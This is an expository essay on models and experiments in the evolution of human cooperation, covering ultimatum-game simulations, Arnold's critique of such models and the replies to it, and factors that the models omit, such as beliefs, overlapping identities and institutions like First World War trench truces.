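Trust collapsed over the 30 rounds when buyers had no information about their partners' past behavior. A visible record of that behavior was enough to make buying worthwhile, even though the partners kept changing and no groups competed. An institution sustained this kind of cooperation between strangers, a role that Boyd and colleagues gave to punishment and contests between groups.

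Bolton and his colleagues also changed the payoffs in a one-off version of the game so that cheating left both players with 70 points, while honesty gave the buyer 120 and the seller 50. The share of honest sellers fell from 37% to 7%, so most of the honesty in the original game seems to have come from a preference for equal outcomes. This fits the suggestion that a concern for fairness could explain much of what people did in Papua New Guinea.

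### A model compared with ultimatum game data

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the other rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would take any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. In experiments, people offer 41.5% of the sum on average, and most often half. The minimum responders would accept is 27.1% on average, so proposers usually offer more than they need to, but responders reject about 16% of offers.

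*Evolution and the ultimatum game* tries to reproduce all of these patterns with evolving agents. One gene sets an agent's offer, and another sets the lowest offer it will accept. To have a child, an agent must collect a certain amount of resources from games within its group and wait a minimum number of games after its previous child. The wait represents pregnancy and infant care. Groups split when they reach a maximum size. They don't fight, but a group with fewer rejections wastes less, has more children and splits more often.

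| | Average offer | Gap between average offer and lowest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| People in experiments | 41.5% | 14 points |
| Agents in one mixed population | about 20% | about 9 points |
| Agents in groups, no minimum wait between births | about 30% | 6–9 points |
| Agents in groups, with a minimum wait | about 40% or more | 16–20 points |

The minimum wait limits what an agent can gain from stinginess. Without it, an agent who keeps more of each sum can reproduce sooner. When agents must wait, extra resources don't bring the next birth forward, but a rejected offer can still delay it, so offering more than most responders demand becomes worthwhile.

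Comparing several patterns at once helped rule out the rival explanation that generous offers result from a high mutation rate. With mutation at 10% per gene instead of 1%, the average offer and the gap still looked like the human data, but the agents rejected over 27% of offers of half or more, whereas people reject about 4%.

However, the fit is sensitive to the price of a child. In the standard version, a child costs exactly what an agent earns during the minimum wait if responders accept every offer. When the price was 8% to 10% higher and the wait was 200 games or more, offers fell to about the level found without a minimum wait. When the price was 6% lower, the average offer rose to 87% in small groups with the longest wait. In groups of up to 100, a slightly lower price often reduced offers to the level found in a single mixed population.

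The paper argues, plausibly, that the time between births would itself evolve to match the available resources, but the model doesn't include this process. The results were much less sensitive when agents had to wait only 25 or 50 games. In groups of up to 20, the results also depended on what happened to an agent left without a partner in an odd-numbered group, a programming detail with no obvious counterpart in human life.

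All the patterns were known before the model existed, so matching them is a weaker test than predicting something new. Average offers in the paper's simulations, which vary group size and birth interval, also cover nearly the same range as those in experiments around the world. But the ranges could overlap even if no single society's offers matched the simulation with its own group size and birth interval. If researchers measured both in societies that have already played the ultimatum game, they could test whether the model correctly predicts which societies make more generous offers.

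### Can such simulations explain anything?

In *How Models Fail*, Arnold (2015) sets a high standard for a simulation that claims to explain real behaviour. It must include all the known causes, and its results must stay the same when its measured inputs vary within their margin of error. We must also learn something from it about the outcome that we couldn't have deduced otherwise. Arnold concludes that after thirty years there have been practically no successful empirical applications of simulations based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

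The best-known attempt concerns sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes leave the shoal in pairs to inspect a predator. In 1987 Manfred Milinski used a mirror to simulate a partner and found that a fish advanced further when its reflection kept up, as a player of tit for tat would. But a fish may also advance further because two are safer than one. Ten years later, Milinski and a colleague concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the fish were cooperating at all. To tell, they would have needed to measure how each choice affected the number of offspring.

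Axelrod explained the informal truces between enemy soldiers in the trenches of the First World War as reciprocity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since the same units faced each other for weeks. Arnold objects that the deadlock was much the same along most of the front, yet truces occurred in only about a third of tours there, according to the sociologist Tony Ashworth. Whether a truce occurred depended mainly on whether elite troops were involved. A modeller could give elite troops different payoffs, but would need Ashworth's historical research to know to do so, and that research already explains the difference without a model.

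Zollman's review of Arnold's book *Explaining Altruism*, published under the same title, replies that most simulations are meant to show that something is possible or to explore what might cause it, so they can fall short of the highest goal of explanation without failing altogether. Zollman also argues that modellers leave out causes deliberately, to study a few mechanisms in isolation, just as physicists use frictionless planes. The review adds that simulations did inspire some laboratory experiments on cooperation, and that results which change with the conditions may simply reflect how hard it is for altruism to evolve.

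Zollman is right that Arnold's first requirement would rule out much of science, but the comparison with physics is less convincing. A physicist can measure friction, add it to the calculation and get a better prediction. Nobody can yet do the same with the number of offspring early humans lost by being altruistic. This makes Arnold's second requirement the more serious problem for group selection models, because their results depend heavily on group size and migration, which have only been estimated roughly.

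Arnold's criticism applies less well to work that starts from evidence. In *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, Fields points to the models of Bowles and Herbert Gintis, which draw on ethnography, biology and behavioural experiments. Fields concedes that these models have a different limitation, because their agents can cooperate from the start. Researchers can use such models to study whether cooperation survives, but can learn little from them about how the mental and physical abilities it requires arose.

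Even Arnold accepts that a proof of possibility can be valuable if it reveals something unexpected, supplies the one missing step in an otherwise good explanation, or describes a mechanism that researchers can trace in real cases. The war model arguably does the first, because it is surprising that two traits that each fail alone can spread together. To show that it does the third, researchers would have to find real wars in which the winners' descendants replaced the losers, as they do in the model.

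### Beliefs, identities, institutions and peace-making

The experiments also point to causes of cooperation and conflict that most of these models leave out, such as people's beliefs about others. In the Dutch experiment, people who expected their teammates to punish more also punished free-riders more themselves, and this link was stronger when there was a rival group. Adding these expectations to the analysis raised the share of differences between individuals that it explained from 8% to 40%. Some people may have assumed that others would do what they did themselves, which would exaggerate the effect. Choi and Bowles's agents have no expectations, so they never attack out of fear of being attacked, or refuse to fight because they think nobody else will.

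People also belong to several groups at once, but each agent in the war model belongs to only one, and everybody else is an outsider. Suppose a population divides in half by party and in half by religion, and the two divisions are unrelated. Half of the rival party then shares a person's religion. Giving agents two memberships would show whether such overlaps make war rarer, or whether conflict leads agents to sort themselves until the divisions coincide.

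Some models include institutions as rules for sharing resources or as a fixed tendency to punish, but the agents rarely create, change or enforce them together. Real institutions can change how people behave without changing their character. A trading site's record of past deals can sustain a market that would otherwise collapse, and an army can make people fight who would prefer not to.

The trench truces involved both institutions and peace-making. Soldiers on each side fired at fixed hours and either aimed at the same spots every time or missed on purpose, so that their officers heard shooting but the enemy could stay safe. They also despised comrades who broke the arrangement. Their commanders eventually ended the truces by ordering raids on enemy trenches, which soldiers couldn't fake because raids left casualties. The deaths also made both sides want revenge.

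Few laboratory games let rival groups cooperate. Böhm and colleagues acknowledge that theirs did not, and Puurtinen and Mappes note that real groups can also trade to their mutual benefit. The war model includes such benefits, but its agents cannot propose a truce, keep one or order others to break it.
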